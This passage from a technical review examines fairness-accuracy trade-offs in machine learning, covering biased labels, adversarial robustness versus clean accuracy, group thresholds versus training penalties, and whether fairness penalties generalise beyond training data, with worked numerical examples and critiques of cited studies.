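Prejudice remover was one of only seven methods that significantly improved fairness in more than half of the scenarios. Adversarial debiasing preserved accuracy better but did less to reduce the gaps in approval and true-positive rates. Reweighting ranked ahead of both penalties on all four measures in the table, although it gave the best trade-off less often. Results also depended heavily on the task. Prejudice remover gave the best trade-off in 54% of scenarios for race in COMPAS but in none for race in Adult.

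The headline percentages show how often performance fell, not by how much. Chen and colleagues report that 42% of the changes were significant falls with a "large" effect, but they calculate effect size by dividing the change by the variation between runs. On Adult, an accuracy of 85% would vary by about 0.3 percentage points between test sets of the size they used, so a fall of only 0.25 points would count as large. Their results are therefore compatible with the small losses in the previous section.

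The 25% figure compares single runs with the average of the original models, so even a method with no effect would look worse on both fairness and performance in about a quarter of runs if the two varied independently. Such variation can't explain the worst result, in which one version of a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs made both worse in 68% of cases.

### When the labels are biased

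Chen and colleagues measured performance against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased against a group, a model that corrects the bias will look less accurate than it is. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) criticise this field for its unstated assumption that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that a fairness constraint can even help training find the most accurate model. They assume that both groups have the same true base rate, that the best possible rule makes errors equally often in each, and that the training data represent group A correctly but lack some positive examples from group B.

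For example, suppose group B has 1,800 people, the best rule approves half of them, and a third of its decisions are wrong. Then suppose a random two-thirds of group B's positive examples are missing from the data.

| Best rule's decision in group B | True positives in the population | Positives left in the data | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 600 | 200 | 300 |
| Refuse | 300 | 100 | 600 |

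Negatives now outnumber positives even among the people whom the best rule approves. A model trained in the ordinary way would therefore refuse everyone in group B. This minimises error on the biased data but raises group B's true error rate from 33% to 50%.

Equal opportunity can prevent this. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it approves 200 of the 300 remaining positives, the same two-thirds true-positive rate as in group A. A model that refused everyone in group B would also have to refuse every positive case in group A, which would add many errors. With these numbers, Blum and Stangl's theorem guarantees that training recovers the best rule if group B makes up less than three-quarters of the population.

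Their results for other methods depend on how the data became biased. The "yes" entries for the two fairness constraints also require that the labels are not too noisy and that group A is large enough.

| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled as negative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

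Demographic parity fails when positives are missing from the data. In the example, the best rule approves half of group A but only 42% of group B (500 of the 1,200 people left in the data), so demographic parity rules it out. Mislabelling positives alone removes nobody from the data, so the best rule would still approve half of each group and satisfy demographic parity, although Blum and Stangl describe similar limitations in that case.

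Simulations also suggest that demographic parity can help with mislabelled data. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) sampled COMPAS so that both groups had equal base rates, and treated its labels as true. They then added biased labels, varying the strength of the bias, and trained models on them. One method penalised the squared gap between the groups' average predictions. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary model when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the original labels, and this advantage grew with the bias.

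When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference in COMPAS's base rates, the fairness methods at first reduced accuracy and helped only once the label bias was strong enough. Separately, if positive examples from the protected group were too rare in the training data, a penalty calculated on those data overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. A penalty calculated on unlabelled data avoided this because the simulation did not distort those data in the same way. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer called the assumption that unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation and objected to the lack of tests on real data.

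*ABCFair* (2024) partly answers the second objection with a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when tested on biased labels, but when they were tested on unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. The methods that appeared to have the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who tested only on biased labels would have preferred the wrong methods. However, this is one dataset, and few others have both kinds of label.

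*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. Studies disagree about which method suits which bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the simulations by Wick and colleagues and concluded that reweighting corrects unrepresentative data but not biased labels, whereas Blum and Stangl proved that their version of reweighting can correct either problem when it occurs alone.

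Zhao and Gordon's argument and this reply therefore differ on the facts, not the mathematics. Zhao and Gordon's bound requires a difference in the true base rates, while Blum and Stangl assume there is none. The recorded data can't show which assumption is correct, because recorded repayment rates of 60% and 30% could reflect a real difference, or a shared rate of 60% with half of group B's repayers mislabelled.

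Whether a label is biased can also depend on what the model is for. In the Adult dataset, the label is a person's income, so the gap between men and women is real if the aim is to predict income. If an employer used income as a substitute for ability, the same label could be biased.

### Accuracy under adversarial changes

The corresponding argument for robustness compares a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy) with its accuracy under the worst changes an adversary is allowed to make (robust accuracy). In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can score highly on both.

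The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the sign of this average is correct about 99.9% of the time on clean data.

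Now let an adversary change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This can't reverse the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, but it moves the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average now has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. The strong feature is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases, and there it conflicts with the weak features. The classifier must follow the weak features in at least 40 of these 50, so it follows the strong feature in at most 20% of conflicts. Under attack, the strong feature is still right in 950 cases, but the weak features now conflict with it, so the classifier gets at most 20% of these right, or 190 cases. In the other 50, all the evidence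 points to the wrong answer. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures, so in this problem robustness lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points. More data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the distribution itself. The argument holds only if the strong feature is imperfect, the remaining information is spread over many weak features, and the adversary's budget is large enough to reverse them.

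Experiments partly supported this account. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With more data, it produced lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. The 2022 survey *A.I. Robustness* lists several studies that found a significant trade-off.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were less robust. On one of its fitted curves, the change an attacker needs to make to an image is about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. But the classifiers had different designs, so the comparison does not show what would happen if a developer made one of them more robust.

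### Separated classes and unlabelled data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets do not resemble this construction. They found that images from different classes in these datasets are separated, whereas the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues follow normal distributions and so can take any value for either label.

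Separation makes a classifier that is both accurate and robust possible. Suppose every image of a cat is at least 2r away from every image of a dog, and define

f(x) = [distance from x to the nearest dog − distance from x to the nearest cat] / 2r

For any cat image, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. If an adversary moves the image by less than r, each distance changes by less than r and f changes by less than 1. So f stays positive, and the image is still classified as a cat. By the same reasoning, f stays negative for dog images. The function is locally Lipschitz, meaning a small change in the input can cause only a proportionately small change in the output.

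The argument proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The formula requires every cat and dog image that could occur, and a developer has only a sample. A new cat photograph may be closer to a dog in the training data than to any cat. The two classes may also be separated in a dataset but not across all possible images, and a large enough budget would exceed any separation.

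Yang and colleagues accept that current robust training methods lower clean accuracy. They attribute this to the methods either failing to make the network smooth enough or generalising poorly to new images. Generalisation improved when they combined robust training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Another reply is that accuracy may fall because there is too little data. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that extra unlabelled data can then reduce the loss of accuracy. A small linear example shows how this could work. Suppose the correct answer always equals feature 1, but both features are zero in all the training examples. A method that keeps weights small gives both features a weight of zero. In use, the features vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for feature 1 and 9 for feature 2, so the average squared error is 1.

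The developer now adds an altered example in which both features equal 1 and the correct answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The error in use rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5, so adding a correctly labelled example has made the model worse.

The developer would see from unlabelled inputs that feature 2 varies widely. Of all the weights that fit the altered example, the developer can choose the ones that least change the original model's predictions on those inputs. These weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and they reduce the error to 0.1.

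This remedy assumes that one model can be both accurate and robust, which is true here but not in the problem Tsipras and colleagues describe. It also needs unlabelled data that resemble the data the model will be used on. If both features had a variance of 1 in the unlabelled inputs, the same procedure would give weights of ½ and ½, and the error in use would again be 2.5.

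## Penalising during training or adjusting the outputs afterwards

A developer can also make a model's decisions fairer without changing the training. In post-processing, the developer trains the most accurate model possible and then changes how its scores become decisions, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. Rodolfa and colleagues did this to equalise recall in public programmes. Supporters of a third view hold that this simple method does as well as any fairness penalty.

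### A threshold for each group

Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant one of three scores, and each score is the true chance of repayment.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 8 |

If the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it lends to 48 of the 60 people in group A who would repay (80%) but 16 of the 40 in group B (40%). Lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 raises its figure to 32 of 40 (80%), so the bank meets equal opportunity. Of the 40 extra borrowers, 16 repay and 24 default. The bank therefore makes eight fewer correct decisions, and its accuracy falls from 74% to 70%.

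Equalised odds is harder to achieve because each group's threshold sets both its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate. After the change, the bank lends to 30% of the defaulters in group A and 47% of those in group B. In this example, no pair of thresholds makes both rates equal across the groups unless the bank approves everyone or nobody.

Hardt and colleagues solve this with random choice. The bank could approve a random two-thirds of the people in group A who score 0.8. In group B it could approve everyone who scores 0.8 and a random third of those who score 0.4. It would then lend to 53% of good borrowers and 20% of defaulters in each group, with an accuracy of about 67%. But it would refuse loans by lottery to 20 people in group A with the top score.

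Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of such rules from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They imagined a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds reduces profit more than equal opportunity because the lender cannot use the scores' greater accuracy for white borrowers. The exact percentages are a poor guide to real lending, because the researchers counted people as defaulting if they defaulted on any account. At a common cut-off score, about 18% of people defaulted in this sense, but only about 2% of new loans did.

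### Why scores can be enough

If a score is the true probability of repayment given everything the bank knows, including the applicant's group, the rest of the file contains no further information about repayment. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfying equal opportunity or equalised odds then needs only the score and the group. They also prove a version for imperfect scores:

loss of the adjusted model ≤ loss of the best fair model + 2√2 · d

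Here the loss runs from 0 to 1, and d measures how far the actual scores are from the ideal ones. The share of people above a threshold can differ between the two sets of scores, and d is the largest such difference at any threshold, among repayers or defaulters in any group.

With d = 0.01, the adjusted model's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points above the best possible. Guaranteeing a difference of at most half a point would require a d below 0.002. Nobody knows the ideal scores for real applicants, so a developer can't calculate d. The theorem explains why post-processing should work well with good scores, but only experiments can show whether ordinary models' scores are good enough.

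### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran the largest such experiment in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that earlier comparisons put post-processing at a disadvantage in two ways. Developers normally used it to make error rates exactly equal, while rival methods left a small gap and so gave up less accuracy. The rival methods also often started from a different underlying model, which might have been better.

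To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. Permitting a small gap can also remove the need for random decisions. For the second problem, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained with a fairness method and chooses new group thresholds for accuracy alone. In the bank example, unprocessing would return group B's threshold to 0.5 and accuracy to 74%. This shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness limit, and the developer can then apply any limit to those scores.

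They trained about 11,000 models in 11 evaluation settings based on six tabular datasets. Five came from the American Community Survey, a US census survey. Each of these had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records and a task such as predicting income or health insurance. The researchers used each of the five twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. The sixth dataset covered medical spending and had about 49,000 records.

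In each setting, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method, with randomly chosen hyperparameters. The combinations used four standard model types with either no fairness method or one of five. Two of the five methods alter the data, and the other three, including two from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, act during training. Cruz and Hardt then picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and adjusted its thresholds.

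In every setting, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. It also took less time to produce, because finding the thresholds added only a small fraction of the training time. The two reductions methods took 10 to 100 times as long to train as an ordinary model, although a third method, FairGBM, added relatively little time.

However, in three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model that the researchers had trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed. They suggest that the extra computation may have improved some of these models. A developer who tried only ordinary training would have missed the best scores on those tasks, though perhaps by very little.

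Some of the 11 settings were also weak tests. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model's gap was already below 0.1 on four of the five census tasks and below 0.01 on two, which left little for any method to improve. The medical data gave wide confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt tested only equalised odds. They did not use image or text data, or test the penalties on group averages or statistical dependence that developers use with neural networks.

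The results of post-processing also depend on how developers carry it out, and one version gave the worst result in the comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues.

### The best possible trade-off

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved that every decision rule on the Pareto frontier applies a threshold to each group's true probabilities, whatever method produced the rule. A rule is on the frontier if improving either its fairness or its performance would make the other worse.

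For demographic parity, the proof works mainly by swapping two decisions within a group. Suppose a bank approves someone in group A with a 0.6 chance of repaying and refuses someone else in group A with a 0.7 chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's approval rate unchanged and raises the expected number of good loans by 0.1. A rule that can be improved by such a swap can't be on the frontier, and only threshold rules can't be improved this way.

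The theorem covers many measures of fairness but only one at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds, which compares two rates. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities and can treat the groups separately.

For some measures, the best rule selects people below a threshold instead of above it. Wilms and Heitz consider a treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms those who do not, and they require the average benefit to be similar in both groups. In their artificial example, most of the frontier consists of rules that treat people in one group only if their probability of disease is *below* a threshold, so the people in that group who are most likely to need treatment do not receive it. A rule can therefore offer the best available trade-off between the two chosen measures and still be hard to defend.

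Wilms and Heitz also compared thresholds with an existing method that optimises accuracy and demographic parity together during training. On the Adult dataset, thresholds applied to an ordinary logistic regression gave higher accuracy at every level of fairness they plotted. However, part of this advantage was unrelated to fairness, because the method that acts during training was less accurate even at the point of highest accuracy, where both methods treated the groups alike. Unprocessing was designed to remove this difference in underlying models. Wilms and Heitz also chose the best thresholds on the same test data they used for the comparison, which slightly favours thresholds.

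A regulator could judge an existing model by comparing it with the frontier. Locating the frontier requires only the distribution of true probabilities in each group, not an accurate prediction for each person. In a lawsuit, the comparison could help show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### When scores discard useful information

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which post-processing does no better than guessing, although an accurate and fair model exists. For example, suppose half of all applicants would repay. Membership of group 1 matches repayment 95% of the time, and a financial record matches it 90% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, the record is unrelated to the group.

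When the record and group membership point to different outcomes, group membership is right about 68% of the time. A model trained only to minimise errors therefore predicts repayment for everyone in group 1 and default for everyone in group 0, whatever their records. Post-processing then has only group membership to work with, so it can meet equalised odds only by making the decision independent of the group, which gives an error rate of 50%. Using the record alone would have met equalised odds with an error rate of 10%.

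The failure occurs because the model outputs a yes or no. A model that outputs probabilities would keep the information in the record:

| Group | Record predicts | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repayment | 0.994 |
| 1 | Default | 0.679 |
| 0 | Repayment | 0.321 |
| 0 | Default | 0.006 |

With a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, the bank would approve exactly the people whose record predicts repayment. Post-processing could not recover this fair rule from the yes-or-no output.

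Adjusting probabilities afterwards is not always enough either. In another example from Woodworth and colleagues, the developer limits the model to one feature, perhaps to keep it simple. Training again selects the group, and no later adjustment can recover the information in the record. A developer who considered fairness during training would have chosen the record instead.

Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods. The developer trains the model on half of the data with an approximate fairness constraint, then uses the other half to adjust its outputs and correct the remaining gap. They prove that this makes nearly the best possible use of limited data. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general, so they propose a looser fairness condition for practical use.

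Cruz and Hardt accept these examples but found nothing like them in their experiments. They suggest that methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, already give close to ideal scores on tabular data. That explanation is less reassuring for small datasets or deliberately simple models.

### When the starting gap is small

In the preprint *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026), Narla reports that adjusting thresholds after training can widen a small gap between groups. Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to 21 combinations of model and dataset and measured the difference in positive prediction rates between groups. The difference grew in three of the four combinations where it started below 0.05 and shrank in nine of the 14 where it started above 0.2.

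The first result is thin evidence of harm. The four combinations come from only two lending datasets, and the increases were small:

| Dataset | Model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm business loans | Logistic regression | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Farm business loans | Gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Consumer loans | Logistic regression | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Consumer loans | Gradient boosting | 0.024 | 0.018 |

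Besides applying a fairness constraint, the tool chose thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among defaulters and among repayers. The original models used a standard threshold. In the farm loans, gradient boosting had predicted default for about 2% of each type of business. After the adjustment it predicted default for 16% to 19%, although only 5% defaulted. When the rates were near 2%, a large absolute gap between them was hardly possible. The ratio between the rates for partnerships and corporations moved closer to 1, from 0.65 to 1.04. Narla acknowledges that the study did not separate the effect of the fairness constraint from the effect of maximising balanced accuracy.

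Four of the five failures with large starting gaps disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. In COMPAS, for instance, the largest gap could depend on seven Asian defendants or a single Native American one. The fifth failure, in a dataset of school results, arose because Narla had chosen the thresholds on the training data. A random forest fits that data almost perfectly, so its scores there were a poor guide to its scores on new people, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate data, the gap fell to 0.007.

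### Group membership and the law

Group thresholds also require the decision-maker to know each person's group when making the decision. A lender may never have collected applicants' race, or the law may forbid using it. In the US, besides the credit rules described earlier, a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, prohibits different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) notes that this applies even when the employer's purpose is affirmative action. European Union law gives more room for such corrections.

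The main practical argument for a penalty is that it uses group membership only during training, and many researchers have claimed that it therefore avoids disparate treatment. But a firm that buys its model from a vendor may have no access to the training process, and post-processing is then one of the few methods it can use.

### Thresholds inside a penalised network

Lohaus and colleagues tested whether penalised networks really avoid treating groups differently. They used nine yes-or-no labels from CelebA, such as "smiling", "young" and "male". For each of the 72 pairs of target label and protected attribute, they trained ResNet-50 networks at 12 values of λ. The penalty was the squared gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its last internal layer.

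In 71 of the 72 pairings, a larger penalty weight tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", the accuracy of predicting gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. Although the penalty was meant to make decisions independent of gender, it led the network to separate men from women more clearly.

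A second network shows how this can work. Lohaus and colleagues trained it to produce two outputs, a score f(x) for the main task and an estimate g(x) of the protected attribute, close to 1 for men and 0 for women. They then combined the two:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

The network's final output is positive when F(x) is above zero. If a₁ is −0.4, a man needs a score about 0.4 higher than a woman, so the formula amounts to a separate threshold for each gender. Since both outputs are weighted sums of the same internal features, the researchers could merge them into one. The merged network has the same structure as a penalised one and doesn't need gender as an input.

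On the "attractive" task, the penalised networks, the merged network and explicit group thresholds had similar accuracy at the same gap in positive decisions between groups. The penalised networks could not reduce the gap below about 0.1, while the other two methods came close to zero. This is some evidence that thresholds also work well on images, although it concerns demographic parity, and Cruz and Hardt studied equalised odds.

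A network can encode gender without using it in its decisions, so Lohaus and colleagues also compared decisions. In some tasks, the merged network's decisions closely matched those of a penalised network. They could also identify people whom the penalised network rejected but would have accepted if their apparent gender had been different. They conclude that such networks practise disparate treatment and are probably unlawful in many situations in the United States, though this is their own legal argument and not a court ruling.

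Their finding may not extend to every penalty or dataset. Gender is easy to detect in photographs of faces, but a loan application may reveal much less about a person's race. Lohaus and colleagues also do not expect the same result from methods that remove group information from a network's internal features, although those methods typically lose more accuracy.

Wilms and Heitz saw a similar pattern in tabular data. At a low level of disparity on Adult, the training-time method had in effect set different, blurred thresholds for the two groups without receiving the protected attribute. They ask whether the law should treat these implicit thresholds differently from open group thresholds if the decisions are much the same. A bank that sets its thresholds openly can at least report the difference between them. With a penalised model, an auditor would have to reconstruct that difference from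 the model's decisions.

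## Whether a fairness penalty's effect survives beyond the training data

A fairness penalty reduces the gap between groups as measured on the training data. A bank or hospital will apply the model to other people, and the gap may be larger among them. The gap may also change when the developer retrains the model or when someone uses it in a different place.

### From training data to new data

For simple models, theory gives some assurance that a penalty's effect will carry over to new data. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, for example, guarantees a limit on the gap on new data if the family of classifiers is not too flexible. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise their training examples, which can make a penalty ineffective. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly but gets 10% of new cases wrong in group A and 20% in group B. The training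 error is zero in both groups, so a penalty on the difference is also zero, and raising its weight has no effect.

A model shows fairness overfitting when its gap between groups is larger on new data than on the training data. Cherepanova and colleagues looked for this in a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They used CheXpert, a public X-ray dataset, and measured the difference in AUC between men and women. The table gives the average difference over the five conditions.

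| Training method | Training images (about 179,000) | Validation images (about 45,000) | Test images (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Min-max loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

On the test images, the equalised-odds penalty nearly doubled the gap. The equal-loss penalty reduced it, but differences between age groups widened for at least one condition. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that fairness penalties applied to the training data are unreliable for large networks and can make them less fair.

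The test set, with about 129 men and 105 women, is too small to support much of this. Even if half of the images showed each condition and the network ranked both sexes equally well, with an AUC of 0.8, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.05, as large as the gap without a penalty. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable because every network was tested on the same images, but the paper gives no figures for how much the gap varies between training runs. On the much larger validation set, no penalty changed the gap by more than 0.004. These results suggest that there was little difference in AUC to remove, rather than that the penalties did much harm.

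The experiment is also an imperfect test of the explanation. The network did not fit its training data perfectly; its average training AUC was about 0.95. In addition, AUC depends on how well a model ranks patients, while the equalised-odds penalty compares average probabilities, so a network could satisfy the penalty on new patients and still rank patients of one sex less accurately. When the researchers applied the penalties to the validation images instead, the AUC gap on those images grew slightly, and they concluded that the penalties were poor stand-ins for that gap.

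Their experiment on face recognition is more informative, because the network had a clear gap between groups during training. The network learned to name the people in CelebA photographs, and in the test it had to match photographs of 1,000 other people to reference photographs. The table shows the effect of an equal-loss penalty on a ResNet-18 network.

| Penalty weight | Training accuracy, men / women | Test accuracy, men / women | Test gap (points) |
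|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% / 94.7% | 93.2% / 88.6% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 79.7% / 80.2% | 93.4% / 89.1% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 32.8% / 34.1% | 90.9% / 86.9% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0% / 0% | 7.1% / 5.9% | 1.2 |

A fairness penalty with a weight of 0.5 reversed the gap on the training data but barely changed it on the test data. Raising the weight to 3 reduced the test gap to 1.2 points, but only because the network could then hardly recognise anyone.

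Another method required a larger margin between women's faces in the network's internal features, to make women easier to tell apart. In a larger network, ResNet-152, this cut the accuracy gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people from the training set. But on photographs of people the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. A developer who ran only the routine check, on new photographs of people from the training set, would have concluded that the method worked.

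Some changes to training did affect the gap among new people. When the researchers relabelled 30% of the men's training photographs with another man's name, the ResNet-18 test gap fell from 4.6 to 3.0 points. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points for women and fell by 0.8 points for men. But on the X-rays, randomly changing labels gave erratic results and reduced the average AUC.

### Overfitting and group size

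In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what determines the size of the fairness generalisation error, which they define as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. On COMPAS they found a noticeable error with ordinary training and with three fairness penalties, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties reduced the error slightly, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

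They also proved upper limits on this error. For demographic parity, with n₀ and n₁ training examples in the two groups and n in total, the simplest version is

error ≤ [1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)] · √(n · I / 2)

if the group sizes are fixed. I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and groups of the people in the training data. It is high when the model depends heavily on which particular people were in the sample, as it does after memorising them.

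The first factor raises the limit when one group is small. With 1,000 examples and I = 1, the limit is about 0.09 for two groups of 500 but 0.24 for groups of 900 and 100. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome, so a dataset with as many women as men can still have a high limit if, say, very few of the women have a positive label.

An upper limit doesn't show how large the error will be. For a network with millions of parameters, the value of I can be so large that the limit exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Laakom and colleagues therefore derived tighter limits from differences in the fairness loss, and on COMPAS these limits closely tracked the measured errors.

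Because group size played a role, the researchers tried a simple remedy. They drew half of each small batch of training examples from each group. The table shows the gap between men's and women's average predictions on COMPAS test data for a penalty on that gap and two penalties on statistical dependence. One of those two, HSIC, relies on similarities between pairs of examples, as MMD does.

| Penalty | 250 training examples: ordinary / balanced batches | 2,500 training examples: ordinary / balanced batches |
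|---|---|---|
| Gap in average predictions | 0.056 / 0.042 | 0.026 / 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 / 0.059 | 0.098 / 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.128 / 0.106 | 0.136 / 0.126 |

Balanced batches reduced the gap in every case shown, by more than 90% for HSIC with 2,500 examples but by only 7% for prejudice remover. Laakom and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but less overfitting may not be the main reason the gap shrank. Overfitting normally decreases as the training set grows, yet HSIC's gap with ordinary batches stayed near 0.10 with ten times as much data. Most of that gap was probably present in training too, and balanced batches may instead have helped the penalty reduce it. The comparison also omits accuracy, so it doesn't show whether balanced batches lowered it.

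### Retraining only the last layer

If a penalty fails because the network can memorise its training data, a developer could apply it to only a small part of the network. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, first trained a ResNet-18 network in the ordinary way. They then replaced the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and trained the new one with a fairness penalty while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Such a layer has about 1,000 adjustable numbers, compared with some 11 million in the whole network.

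The method assumes that ordinary training has already learned the right features. Mao and colleagues checked this with a network that predicts whether a person in a CelebA photograph has blond hair. Blond men make up about 1% of the images, and the network's accuracy in its worst group was 27%. They then cut out the hair from some photographs, placed it on a grey background and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 86% on the remaining images. The network's features therefore contained the necessary information about hair, even though its original last layer had used them badly.

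The main comparison measures the equalised-odds gap, defined here as the larger of the differences between men and women in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. Each figure is an average of 20 runs.

| Method | Training gap | Test gap | Weighted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, penalty | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.914 |
| Last layer, no penalty | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.913 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.908 |
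| Last layer, penalty | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.901 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.892 |

The first row is the clearest example of fairness overfitting in this literature. The penalised network reached 100% accuracy and no gap on the training data, but on new photographs one of its error rates differed by 50 percentage points between men and women. Unlike the X-ray study, this experiment measured the kind of gap the penalty was meant to reduce. It does not show whether the penalty helped, because Mao and colleagues give no equalised-odds gap for a whole network trained without the penalty.

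Retraining only the last layer reduced the gap even without a penalty. Balanced data and the penalty each reduced it further, and the two worked best together. On UTKFace, another collection of face photographs, a last-layer penalty alone reduced the test gap only from 0.152 to 0.140. Balanced data alone reduced it to 0.104, and both together reduced it to 0.026, with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy. The penalty reduced the gap much more when the groups were the same size, which fits Laakom and colleagues' emphasis on imbalance.

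The small number of parameters may not be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues also tried retraining other parts of the network on the balanced data with the penalty. Retraining any part except the input layer avoided the overfitting, and retraining an early block of layers typically worked best. Starting from a network that had already learned useful features, and using balanced data, may matter more than retraining the last layer specifically.

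The 20 runs reduce the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test images, because they all used the same 180 test photographs of blond men. The true-positive rate for this group therefore has a standard error of three or four percentage points. The fall from 0.499 to 0.107 is far too large to be sampling error, but the difference between 0.153 and 0.107 is less certain.

### From one training run to another

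Retraining a model with the same data, penalty and settings can still produce a different fairness gap. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of this variation to the order in which the program processes the training data. They trained small networks on US census data to predict high incomes, and measured the gap between men and women as the average of the differences in their true-positive and false-positive rates.

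The program normally reshuffles the data before each epoch, or complete pass through the training set. In one set of 50 runs, the researchers varied the networks' starting parameters but kept the same sequence of shuffles, and the final gaps varied little. In another 50 runs, they kept the starting parameters and varied the shuffles, and the gaps varied about as much as when both changed. When two networks had different starting parameters but the same shuffles, their gaps rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for networks with the same starting parameters but different shuffles. The pattern held for two other tasks, including detecting smiles in CelebA.

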